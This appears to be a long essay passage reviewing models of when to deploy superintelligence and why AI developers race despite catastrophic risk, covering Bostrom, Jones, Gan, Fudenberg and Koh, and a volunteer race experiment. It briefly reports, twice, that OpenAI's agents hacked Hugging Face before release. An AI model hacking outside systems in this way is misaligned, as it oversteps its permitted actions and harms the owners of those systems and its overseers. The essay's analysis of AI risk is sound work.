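The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the medical case more strongly in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). Critics often compare AI companies to people playing Russian roulette. Bostrom prefers the comparison with a heart patient who will soon die without an operation but might die during it. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing.

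His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. If medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would live for about 1,400 more years. Launching therefore raises life expectancy when

(1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any risk of extinction below 97%.

This figure depends heavily on the centuries of added life. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the 40 years count as about 18 and the 1,400 as about 33, which lowers the limit from 97% to about 44%. If life after the launch were also twice as good as life now, the discounted limit would rise to about 72%. Bostrom also considers people who value each extra year less than the one before, and notes that few would accept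 a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them at once. He models this with mild risk aversion, based on studies of how people value their health, which makes him somewhat more cautious but doesn't change the overall pattern.

Suppose a treatment were certain to kill 96% of humanity and let the other 4% live for 1,400 years. Average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 56, yet almost nobody would think it right to use it. For an individual who doesn't know which group they will be in, this is the same bet as a 96% chance of extinction. Jones acknowledges that his calculation treats a 10% chance of extinction like the certain death of 10% of the population, whereas many people feel that extinction is worse. Adding up individual life expectancies cannot capture either reaction.

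### The value of waiting

A patient might postpone an operation if surgeons were getting better at it. Bostrom's next model allows for this. Each year of waiting costs people now alive about a 2.5% chance of dying before the launch, but it also gives researchers time to make the AI safer. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch, *m*₁ the much lower rate after a success, and *r* the rate at which safety work shrinks the risk. Rearranging Bostrom's formula for the best launch date shows that people should stop waiting when the risk has fallen to

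*p* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*).

If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, people should launch the AI once the risk falls to about 19%. The best delay is then eight months if the risk starts at 20%, and more than nine years if it starts at 50%. If safety work removes half the risk each year, people should wait until the risk falls to about 3%, which takes just under four years from 50%. If safety work removes only 1% a year, they should launch once the risk is down to 69%, since most of them would die before the AI became much safer.

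Bostrom expects safety work to speed up once researchers can examine the finished system and use its help. In one of his scenarios, the system already exists, and the risk falls by 70% a year for about four months and by 25% a year for the following year. If the starting risk is 20% or 50%, the best choice is to pause for 16 months before deployment. His phrase for this policy, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", means reaching the capability quickly and then pausing.

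The burst of progress is an assumption, though a reasonable one. The larger problem with his advice is that a system powerful enough to be a rival might cause a catastrophe before its official launch. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face without having been publicly released. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models danger throughout development. Some of it comes from using a capable system, and some from training a stronger one whose properties nobody knows yet. Safety knowledge reduces both. An extra month of development gives researchers more time to learn, but it also adds a month of exposure to existing systems, which is its only effect if they learn nothing about safety.

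In Gan's main example, safety work is productive and waiting is extremely valuable. Extending the most dangerous period of development from 18 months to 69 lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%. These are scenario figures, not forecasts, and the assumed rate of safety learning comes from another group's judgement about how much regulation would help. But the example illustrates how misleading it can be to compare only building now with never building. In that comparison, a 75% risk might be barely acceptable or unacceptable, depending on how much people value longer life, but the option of waiting and facing a risk of about 4% is left out.

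*‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (Houlden, 2024) extends Jones's model to include pauses. In August 2025, Houlden corrected an error in the code and found that pausing was the best choice in some cases. Jones had noted that it may be best to delay AI until people can no longer make it safer.

Society can also spend money to make AI safer. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the same estimate as the earlier calculation for society, that avoiding a 1% risk of extinction is worth more than a year of US output. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the US gave up about 4% of a year's output in response to a disease that killed roughly 0.3% of those at risk. Jones's main estimate is that society should spend 15.8% of its output on reducing a 1% risk from AI over the next decade. This assumes that such spending is fairly effective, with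 a whole year's output removing half of the risk that money can remove. The best amount can be zero if the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it, but in most of the cases he considers, at least 1% of output a year is justified, even if nobody cares about future generations. A government that spent far less would be taking a worse gamble than it needed to, whatever the gains from AI.

Bostrom's main reply to those who want a long delay is that a pause could go wrong in practice. Development might move to less careful countries or into secret military programmes. Computers and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, causing AI capabilities to jump when it ended. A government strong enough to enforce a worldwide ban might become tyrannical, or the ban might never end. He concludes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

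### People not yet born

Bostrom's paper is about the interests of people alive today. Including future generations can change the answer completely. If humanity could survive for another million years, waiting a century to build AI that could rival us would delay its benefits for at most one ten-thousandth of that time. From the point of view of everyone who might ever live, the delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by slightly more than 0.01 percentage points. Bostrom argued in 2003 that very long delays could be justified on these grounds.

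Even then, waiting is risky, because a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic might destroy humanity in the meantime. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs that danger against the danger of launching AI. In the model, the best time to launch is when another year of waiting would reduce the AI risk by no more than the chance that something else destroys humanity that year. If that chance were 0.1% a year and safety work removed a tenth of the AI risk each year, humanity should wait until the AI risk had fallen to about 1%. On Bostrom's figures, people who care only about their own survival would launch at 19%, because an individual is much more likely to die in a given year than humanity is. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and warned that it would be rational for selfish actors to accept even more.

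Jones finds that if AI brings infinite wealth and halves mortality, giving more weight to the future can raise the acceptable risk of extinction above 90%, because every later generation would also live longer. In a population with a fixed number of births, doubling the length of life doubles the number of people alive at any time, so someone who adds up everyone's welfare would accept up to a 50% risk of extinction to achieve it. This reasoning holds only if humanity would never find another way to live longer. If it would reach the same medicine a century later without the gamble, the gamble would benefit a few generations and put all the others at risk.

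Readers of the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected strongly that it left out future people. One pointed out that earlier generations who reasoned this way would have staked humanity's future on tiny chances of immortality. Bostrom replied that voters and governments also give little weight to people who might live thousands of years from now. He is probably right, but people can care less about future people and still care whether there are any. He also says that he would not endorse his approach as a complete view and is examining one component of a broader ethics.

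Governments may be unable to use the opposite argument either. In *Longtermism’s Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley point out that taking concern for the very distant future seriously would demand extreme sacrifices from people alive today. They argue that a democratic government cannot make policy on that basis and doesn't need to, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

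### Whether the benefits need a rival

All these calculations compare a future with very powerful AI to a future without it. That is the wrong comparison if less dangerous systems could provide many of the same benefits. An AI that proposes drugs or reads medical images doesn't have to control money, computers or its own operation. Jones mentions that AI is already helping medicine with protein folding, drug discovery and evaluating images.

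Under his formula, with a coefficient of 2, AI that raises growth to 10% a year and halves mortality justifies a risk of 29%. If safer tools would have halved mortality anyway, the rival system would contribute only the extra growth, and the acceptable risk would fall to about 4%. The same change would undermine Bostrom's 97%. If other medicine could already keep people alive for 1,400 years, superintelligence would be worth the risk only if it improved their lives or protected them from other dangers.

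Bostrom accepts that effective anti-ageing treatments would justify a longer delay. In the scenario above with a starting risk of 50%, the best pause lengthens from 16 months to more than six years if people's death rate is already as low as that of healthy 20-year-olds. But he doubts that AI just short of superintelligence would lower mortality quickly, because new treatments have to pass clinical trials and then reach billions of people.

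The same obstacles would slow a superintelligence's cures. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) explains that production depends on many tasks, and the ones machines cannot yet do hold back the rest. These weak links delay the benefits of AI but may make its dangers arrive sooner, since a hacker needs to break only one link to cause great harm. If the faster growth and lower mortality began 20 years after the risk of extinction, Jones's limit of 29% would fall to about 21%.

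Defenders of rival AI can reply that tools may not be enough. Reversing ageing might take an enormous research programme, and a system that could run laboratories and pursue its own ideas might finish it decades sooner than people could with narrower tools. This is plausible, but nobody knows how much of the medical benefit depends on such a system. To judge the gamble, we would need to know how much such a system would add to the best safer alternative, and neither Jones's 29% nor Bostrom's 97% measures that.

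### Whether anyone may take the gamble for others

Smith compares the AI companies to a salesman offering a microwave oven that might destroy the human race. A householder can turn the salesman away, and a heart patient normally consents to surgery, but nobody can opt out of a catastrophe that someone else causes. Another critic of Bostrom's online paper complained that it leaves the decision to a planner who counts years of life, as if the patient's wishes did not matter.

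Bostrom answers that a doctor can work out the odds of an operation without claiming the right to perform it. This is a fair defence of the calculation, but it does not justify a company using the result as permission.

People's interests also differ too much for one person's consent to stand in for another's. If safety work removes a tenth of the risk each year, Bostrom's formula implies that someone with 10 years to live should want a launch once the risk has fallen to 48%, while someone with 60 years to live should wait until it reaches 13%. Poor and sick people have less to lose and more to gain, and Bostrom thinks giving their interests extra weight would favour an earlier launch. But many people care about their children or humanity as well as themselves, and they may reject a bet that would lengthen their own expected lives. In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström calls the argument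 for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances, although at 58 he has more to gain from an early launch than most younger people do.

The strongest answer to the consent objection is that waiting imposes a risk too. About 62 million people die each year, and nobody asked them whether to delay research that might have saved them. Requiring everyone's consent to a risk would also rule out almost everything. Governments routinely permit activities that endanger people who have not agreed to the risk, such as driving and nuclear power.

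But those who wait do not cause deaths from disease in the way that a developer would cause an extinction, and most moral views treat killing people as worse than failing to save them. A decision to wait can also be reversed, although too late for those who die in the meantime. When a government permits driving or nuclear power, it answers to voters, sets safety rules and can reverse its decision after an accident. It could decide about AI that could rival humanity in a similar way, through a public process that doesn't require everyone's agreement but that people accept even when they lose. Private companies have no comparable authority to make that decision for eight billion people, even if their estimate of the odds is correct.

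## Why competitors who fear a disaster may still race

Companies that would all prefer to slow down may still keep racing, because each company's best choice depends on what the others do. Economists study such choices with simple models called games.

Suppose two firms are developing AI, and each can either race or pause. If both make the same choice, each earns 60. If only one races, it earns 100 and the other earns 20. A disaster leaves both with nothing. The chance of disaster is 5% if both pause, 10% if one races and 15% if both race. A firm whose rival pauses can expect 57 if it also pauses (95% of 60) and 90 if it races (90% of 100). A firm whose rival races can expect 18 if it pauses (90% of 20) and 51 if it also races (85% of 60). Racing is better in both cases, so both firms race and expect 51 each, although each could have expected 57 if both had paused.

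The outcome changes if racing is more dangerous. In the table below, both firms still face a 5% risk if they both pause.

| Risk if one races | Risk if both race | Both pause | Race while rival pauses | Pause while rival races | Both race | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 57 | 90 | 18 | 51 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 45% | 55% | 57 | 55 | 11 | 27 | Stag hunt |
| 60% | 90% | 57 | 40 | 8 | 6 | Harmony |

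In a *prisoner's dilemma*, racing is best for each firm whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if both had paused. In a *stag hunt*, each firm does best by matching the other. The name comes from a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but who will each chase a hare if they expect the others to leave. In *harmony*, pausing is best for each firm whatever the other does.

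In a stag hunt, a firm will pause if it has good reason to believe that its rival is pausing. In a prisoner's dilemma, that reassurance doesn't help, because a firm that is sure its rival will pause can still earn 90 by racing. Racing earns a firm 33 more than pausing, whatever its rival does, so it takes a penalty to make both pause, and a fine of 34 would be enough. An executive who calls for everyone to slow down could be sincere in either game, but only in a stag hunt would the executive's firm keep an agreement to pause without enforcement.

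A high chance of disaster is not enough to stop a race. If one firm is already racing at a 45% risk of disaster, a second firm might raise the risk to 55% by joining. Most of that risk is there whether or not the second firm joins, and joining more than doubles its expected profit. With these profits, the second firm would stay out only if joining cut the chance of avoiding disaster by more than two-thirds.

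The example also treats a disaster as no worse than earning nothing, though managers who expected to die in it would presumably count it as a loss. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a firm's own racing adds five percentage points to the risk, so its managers would hold back only if they counted the disaster as a loss of more than 660, or 11 times what a firm earns when the two firms are level.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a philosophy teacher's online post from August 2026, disputes one common version of the claim that nobody can stop building AI because it is an arms race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about two rival states. In its model, each state can pause or race to superintelligence with a 15% risk of catastrophe. Its best choice depends on how bad a catastrophe would be compared with the value of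 winning, how far ahead one state is, how much the winner gains over the loser, and how sure both are that superintelligence is possible. States that are nearly level and fear defeat more than catastrophe will race. If they think a catastrophe would be worse than defeat, they face a stag hunt, in which each prefers to pause if the other pauses but to race if the other races. If they think it would be much worse, both pause.

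In the model, one firm may also pause while the other races, but only if the firms differ. The front-runner pauses because it expects to win and fears a catastrophe, while the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. Roussel and colleagues argue that expert statements and opinion polls show a rise in the perceived harm from losing control, which would make a pause more attractive. They may be right about the direction, but they accept that the conditions for a stable pause currently look limited.

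### Safety traded for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early formal model of an AI race. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and *μ*, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. If *μ* is large, differences in capability affect who wins more than differences in safety level do.

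A team gets a payoff of 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, where *e* measures enmity. When *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team reduces its safety level by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. The cost is the extra danger in cases where it would have won anyway, which is *ε*/*n*. The teams reach a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which nobody can gain by departing alone, when the gain equals the cost:

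*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*),

up to the maximum of 1. With *μ* at 2 and enmity at 1, two teams take full precautions. Five teams choose a safety level of 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. Each of the five is less likely to win, so its own carelessness is less likely to matter. Halving the enmity between them would lower the chance of disaster to 20%.

More information makes the race more dangerous. The formulas for the three cases that Armstrong and colleagues consider give these chances of disaster, again with *μ* at 2 and enmity at 1:

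| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

When everyone's capability is public, the most capable team always wins, but its lead limits how careful it can be. If it is ahead by *Δ*, it chooses a safety level of *Δ*/*e*. If it were any more cautious, the runner-up would gain by taking fewer precautions and overtaking it. A team that is barely ahead therefore takes almost no precautions.

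Both results have exceptions. If each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, adding teams can make the race safer, because only weak teams take large risks and a weak team is unlikely to beat several others. With *μ* at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to about 1.3%. When skill matters little and enmity is low, full information can be safer than each team knowing only its own capability. With two teams and both *μ* and enmity at 0.5, full information lowers the chance of disaster from 78% to 67%, although complete ignorance is still safer, at 50%.

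*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety while developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they spend more of it on speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives. Above a critical market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

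### When the disaster cancels out

Why would anyone race at an expected loss? *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* gives an answer that applies once a race is under way. Two players are ready to deploy a powerful AI. The winner's prize is *V*, deployment costs *I*, and a disaster would cost each player *D*. The AI is safe with probability *π*. If the loser gets no share of the prize, the expected payoffs are

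leader: *π* × *V* − (1 − *π*) × *D* − *I*

follower: −(1 − *π*) × *D*.

The disaster term is the same whether a player leads or follows, so it cancels when the player compares the two. Leading is better whenever *π* × *V* is greater than *I*, however large *D* is.

Suppose the prize is 50, deployment costs 10, each player loses 400 in a disaster, and the AI has an 80% chance of being safe. The leader expects to lose 50 and the follower expects to lose 80, so each player prefers to deploy first. If the disaster were ten times worse, the leader would expect to lose 770 and the follower 800, so leading would still be better by 30.

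The *suicide region* is the range of prizes for which players deploy despite expecting a loss. In this example it runs from 12.5, above which leading is better than following, to 112.5, above which deployment would be worthwhile even without a rival. A disaster ten times worse would raise the upper limit to 1,012.5. Players would deploy no sooner, but they would expect to lose from more of the deployments they would have made anyway. The probability of disaster still matters, because the winner enjoys the prize only if the AI is safe. With a prize of 50, neither player would want to lead if the chance of a safe outcome were below 20%.

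A larger potential disaster can speed up the race if each player thinks it is safer than its rival. If the disaster would mean a loss of 400, and a player puts the chance of a safe outcome at 80% if it leads and 70% if its rival does, then leading reduces its expected loss by 40. That gain would justify deploying the AI even if the prize were worth nothing. The paper's term for it is the saviour premium. Because the premium grows with the size of the disaster, the players who worry most about the disaster have the strongest reason to race.

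Nuclear deterrence is different because a state that does not strike first can expect to survive as long as its rival also holds back. The more destructive a war would be, the less attractive a first strike becomes. In the paper's model of the AI race, holding back gives no protection, because the rival will deploy an AI that is just as dangerous.

The result depends heavily on that assumption. The comparison covers leading and following but leaves out the case in which nobody deploys. If both players held back in the example, neither would lose anything. A player who trusted its rival to hold back would hold back too, because deploying would mean an expected loss of 50. The suicide region is therefore closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma. Fear of a shared disaster will not make a player leave a race that it expects to continue without it, but that fear could help the players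 agree to stop.

Sharing the prize would also reduce the pressure to race. In the example, the follower would need about 47% of the prize for the players to wait as long as a planner who counted both their losses would want. Making the leader liable could achieve the same result, but the liability would have to be twice one player's loss from the disaster. That is 800 here, or 16 times the value of the prize.

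### Racing, pacing or either

Real firms can watch each other and change course. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model this with three state variables, the quantities that describe the situation at any moment. Two are the firms' capabilities, *A*₁ and *A*₂. The third is a safety threshold, the level of capability that safety research and institutions can currently handle. Each firm can develop at any speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). The threshold rises at a constant speed *g* that is less than 1.

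There is no risk while both firms are at or below the threshold. Once the more capable firm passes it, both face a hazard rate that may rise as the firm gets further ahead of safety. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, the first firm's profit at any moment is

exp(*α* × *A*₁ − *β* × *A*₂),

and the second firm's is the mirror image. At full speed, a firm's own development makes its profit grow at rate *α*, and its rival's development reduces that growth by *β*. Since *α* is larger than *β*, both firms' profits grow when they advance together.

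Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of racing from the threshold as a single effective hazard rate. They compare racing at full speed with pacing, in which firms that are level with the threshold advance only as fast as it does. There are three regimes:

- If the effective hazard is below (1 − *g*) × (*α* − *β*), racing is an equilibrium, and firms that start level at the threshold cannot keep pacing permanently.
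- If it is between that value and (1 − *g*) × *α*, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If it is higher still, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

Suppose *α* is 20% a year, *β* is 10% and the safety threshold rises at half the firms' maximum speed. The boundaries are then hazard rates of 5% and 10% a year. If both firms pace, each loses 5 percentage points of profit growth a year, so they prefer pacing only if it removes a greater danger than that. A firm that slows down while its rival always races loses 10 points, because the rival's progress still hurts it.

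At a constant hazard of 7% a year and a discount rate of 12%, a firm's future profits have these values, in multiples of its current yearly profit:

| | Rival always paces | Rival always races |
|---|---|---|
| Firm always paces | 14 | 5 |
| Firm always races | 25 | 11 |

The firms would face a prisoner's dilemma if they had to commit themselves forever, but each can instead promise to go slowly as long as the other does and to race if the other breaks away. A firm that broke away would then expect a payoff of about 11 instead of 14, so both have reason to keep going slowly. Racing can also persist, because if each firm expects the other to race whatever happens, slowing down alone would only make it fall behind.

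When the chance of disaster is below 5% a year, both firms are better off racing, so neither wants an agreement to slow down. A constant risk of 4.9% a year adds up to about a 39% chance of disaster within a decade. The firms accept this risk because, in the model, they count only their lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that slowing down would be easier to sustain if firms also counted harm to society.

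Pacing has to begin before capabilities get too far ahead of safety. Firms that are level with each other and slightly above the threshold pause until safety catches up. If they are too far above it, they race on, because pausing would mean giving up too much growth and staying exposed for too long. Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain, mainly because firms give up less growth by staying safe. But when the hazard rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

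Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that rivals learn about a new model only when its developer releases it. This lag lets a firm race secretly and build a lead before its rival responds. Pacing fails at any lag if the hazard is below the lower boundary, and can survive any lag if the hazard is above the upper one. Between the boundaries, it survives only if the lag is short enough. With the same illustrative numbers, the longest lag pacing can survive is about six and a half years at a hazard of 7%, a year and a half at 5.5%, and little more than three months at 5.1%. Joint racing also remains an equilibrium at every lag.

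Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies, such as the research organisation METR, could shorten the lag by revealing internal progress. Their calculation may underestimate the danger of secrecy because it only includes risk from a model after its release, and the agents that hacked Hugging Face created risk before any release.

### How much pressure comes from the prize

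Gan uses a calibrated example with three identical developers to estimate how much each cause contributes to racing. He measures this with the *racing hurdle*, the reduction in total hazard a developer would demand before accepting one more month of delay. Let *N* be the number of developers, *r* the monthly discount rate, *κ* how strongly an earlier arrival improves the odds of winning a commercial prize, and *q* that prize's share of the industry's value. The hurdle has three parts.

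| Source of pressure | Formula | Size per month |
|---|---|---|
| Discounting, because delay postpones profits | *r* | 0.25% |
| External harm, because each developer counts only a third of the hazard it adds | (*N* − 1) × *r* | 0.5% |
| Contest, because arriving earlier improves the odds of winning the prize | *κ* × (*N* − 1) × *q* | 7.5% |

The total is about 8.3%. A rule that set the same research speed for every developer would leave only the 0.25% due to discounting, because no developer could gain on another and the industry would take all of the hazard into account.

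The contest's large share comes from an assumption, not a measurement. Gan assumed that racing developers put half of their computing power into capability research, then set the contest's strength to produce that behavior. In the resulting example, a one-year head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by 2.5. The calculation does show that discounting and external harm alone are too weak to produce racing at that speed when the risk is so high.

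In this example, racing carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Removing only the contest lowers it to 12%, removing only the external harm lowers it to 33%, and removing both lowers it to about 6%. The contest therefore accounts for 91% of the drop from 75% to 6% if it is removed first, 39% if it is removed second, and 65% on average. The order matters because the two pressures multiply. A developer that counts only a third of the hazard it creates gives three times as much weight, relative to that hazard, to everything it gains from speed, including better odds of winning the prize.

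If racing has a 25% chance of causing a catastrophe, competition for the prize accounts for 69% of the gap when it is removed first and 20% when it is removed second. Its average share falls to 44%, and external harm, which companies leave out of their calculations, becomes slightly more important. Someone who thinks AI is only moderately dangerous should therefore worry somewhat less about competition relative to external harm.

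Restraint by one developer achieves much less than a common rule on speed. If one of the three slows to the speed that would be best for the group, the other two cut the share of computing power they spend on capability research from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, but that drop is only 27% of what a common rule would achieve. Extra safety work also has a limited effect if developers can still choose their own speed. If every developer raises the share of computing power it spends on safety from 5% to 25%, they also race harder, and the risk falls only to 54%. Combined with a common rule on speed, the same safety effort lowers the risk to about 4%.

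For this reason, Gan expects the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to have little effect on how fast companies develop AI. Six AI and chip companies signed the accord, a set of voluntary commitments, in September 2026. It provides for audits and safety controls but does not limit the pace of development.

The chance of catastrophe from racing also rises with the number of developers, from 53% with two to 75% with three and 81% with four. Gan gives each new developer its own computing power, whereas Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divide a fixed pool among more firms. Both find that extra competition increases the danger, though Gan shows this only for the cases calculated.

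### Why the models disagree

In all these models a disaster harms every player, but the models differ in how much danger one player can remove by holding back. In the suicide-region model, holding back removes none, because the rival deploys an equally dangerous AI instead, so even the prospect of an enormous disaster deters no one. In Gan's model, each developer creates a third of the hazard, so one that slows down makes everyone somewhat safer. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a leader can remove the danger entirely for as long as it stays at the safety threshold, so greater danger leads to pacing.

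A smaller advantage from leading also makes a pause more likely. If the leader in the opening example earned only 62 and the follower 58, both firms would pause even at the lowest of the three levels of danger. Roussel and colleagues likewise find that a pause is easier to sustain when the winner's advantage is smaller. In the suicide-region model, by contrast, the winner gains nearly complete and permanent dominance. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a follower can catch up, and a leader may slow down to let it do so. Temporary leads seem a reasonable description of companies selling similar AI products. A winner-takes-all race would be a better description if the first superintelligence could stop anyone else from building another, but that possibility is only an assumption in the models.

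Another difference is whether a firm can start again after stopping. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies firms that can't. In its model, the danger comes only from further development, so it ends when both firms stop. Suppose profits again grow at 20% a year from a firm's own development and shrink at 10% from its rival's, while the hazard rises as capabilities advance. The firms would do best together if both stopped when the hazard reached 10% a year. But a firm that stopped then could not threaten to resume, and its rival would continue alone until the hazard reached 20%. Both therefore continue to 20%, even if they can see each other perfectly. At that point each is willing to stop if the other does, and since each would immediately see the other stop, neither goes further.

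The ability to resume racing after a pause can support restraint, because it lets firms respond to a rival's racing by racing too. That threat makes pacing possible in the middle regime of *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. However, a pause is weaker evidence of a firm's intentions if the firm can end it at any time.

The models differ most on whether rivals should see each other's capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues find that knowing everyone's capability usually makes the race more dangerous. In their model, teams choose their precautions once, and a team that knows its lead is small can protect it only by being less careful. Fudenberg and Koh find that hiding capabilities makes pacing harder. In their newer model, safety advances at a fixed speed whatever the firms do, and a firm that sees its rival slow down can do the same. The older model therefore leaves out the benefit of a visible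 slowdown, and the newer one leaves out the temptation to cut precautions when a rival is close.

*Racing to Ruin* describes how openness can both help and hinder efforts to stop a race. If news that a firm has stopped takes too long to reach its rival, the stopping firm loses ground and remains in danger in the meantime. Both firms may therefore race forever, which makes disaster certain. But faster news can undermine an agreement when firms do not trust each other. Suppose each fears that the other is a fanatic who will never stop. They could agree to stop on the same day, but if each would soon find out whether the other had kept its word, each may prefer to carry on and check first, in which case neither stops.

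In one example, a firm thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is rational, but the risk of disaster is so high that even this little trust can matter. The outcome depends on how long news about the rival takes to arrive, compared with the average time before a disaster if racing continues. If the news takes more than about 2.3 times as long on average, the firms can stop together. If it takes between 0.56 and 2.3 times as long, they race until disaster, because checking on the rival before stopping has become too attractive. If it takes less than 0.56 times as long, stopping first becomes worthwhile, since a rational rival will quickly follow. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore make things worse, even if a large one would help.

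Seeing a rival's progress may also be more dangerous near the end of a race. According to the suicide-region paper's discussion of verification, a player who sees that its rival is years from deployment has time to work on safety, but one who sees that its rival is about to win may rush out an unsafe AI to avoid losing everything. Sharing the prize would reduce that temptation.

Publishing research findings has a different effect from publishing a company's position in the race. If every developer in Gan's model immediately published all its capability findings, nobody could get ahead and each would bear all the hazard its research added, so they would slow to the pace that a common rule would set. In practice, developers publish late and leave out private research, and publishing would also help foreign competitors. An inspector could instead confirm that a company was keeping to an agreed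 speed without revealing its methods or exact position. Rivals would then have the evidence they need to slow down too, but a company slightly behind would learn less about whether one last sprint could win.

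## What people and companies do in a race

In the models of racing, competitors work out their best choice and take it. Real people may be more careful or more reckless than that. Researchers can test this by having volunteers race for money. In 2026 the heads of several AI companies said publicly that development should slow down, so we can also test it by comparing their words with what their companies did.

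### A race between volunteers

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online, paired them with strangers and asked each to act as a company competing for "technological supremacy". Their main analysis covers 338 participants.

In each round, both players chose between safe and unsafe development at the same time. A safe choice moved a player's company forward one step, and an unsafe choice moved it one and a half. Unsafe development also earned more points in the round. Two safe players earned 1 point each and two unsafe players earned 2 each, while an unsafe player facing a safe one earned 2.4 and left the other with 0.6. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. When the game ended, the player whose company had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and players who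 tied split the prize.

Only a winner faced any danger. A winner who had chosen unsafe development every time faced the maximum risk of a "setback", which wiped out everything they had earned in the race. One who had chosen it half the time faced half that risk. The maximum was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. For a race of nine rounds, the average length, the rules imply these expected earnings in points:

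| A player's choices | Rival's choices | 10% maximum risk | 60% maximum risk | 90% maximum risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | Always safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Always unsafe | Always unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Always unsafe | Always safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Unsafe once | Always safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Always safe | Always unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Two reckless players do slightly better than two careful ones when the maximum risk is 10%, but much worse when it is 60% or 90%. Even then, a player who expects the rival to be careful can still win by taking a single unsafe step, and the temptation to do so barely shrinks as the maximum risk rises.

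From the second round on, players chose unsafe development 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% of the time in both the 60% and 90% groups. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful in the 90% group than in the 60% group, but found no difference. A winner who chose unsafe development at the average rate would have had a 34% chance of losing everything in the 60% group and a 51% chance in the 90% group.

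The higher rate in the 10% group is less informative than it looks. The researchers added that group after seeing how the first two behaved. About 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. The difference in rates was not statistically significant in an analysis that accounted for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

Before the race, each participant chose one of six bets on a coin flip, ranging from a certain 28 points to an even chance of 2 or 70. People who chose the riskier bets were no more likely to develop unsafely. This could mean that competition makes cautious people act like bold ones, or that a single bet doesn't predict well how someone will play a longer game.

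A rival's behaviour was a better predictor. When a rival chose unsafe development, a player's odds of choosing it in the next round were about 2.4 times as high, enough to raise a 50% chance to about 70%. The link was weaker and narrowly missed statistical significance in an analysis that allowed for lasting differences between pairs.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker still. When both players had just chosen safe development, the one who was behind seemed more likely to switch to unsafe development. If being behind had no such effect, a link this strong would appear by chance about 5% or 11% of the time, depending only on whether the analysis accounts for each player's first choice. After players had chosen unsafe development themselves, those who were ahead tended to take more risks than those who were behind. Fernández Domingos and Han did not plan any of these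 analyses in advance, so another experiment would have to confirm the results.

Volunteers playing for a few pounds are a rough stand-in for companies. The volunteers could not talk to each other, sign a contract or ask a government to enforce one. They also had no customers who might prefer a reliable product. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that liability, coordination and the value of reliable systems can keep competition from reducing safety.

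The design has two limitations that matter more than the small stakes. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how much more safely people would have acted without one. A setback also hurt only the winner, whereas an AI catastrophe would kill the people who lost the race or refused to join it too, so the experiment does not test whether people race towards a shared disaster. It gives some support to the narrower claim that carelessness by one competitor makes carelessness by the other more likely.

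### Expert opinion on speed and safety

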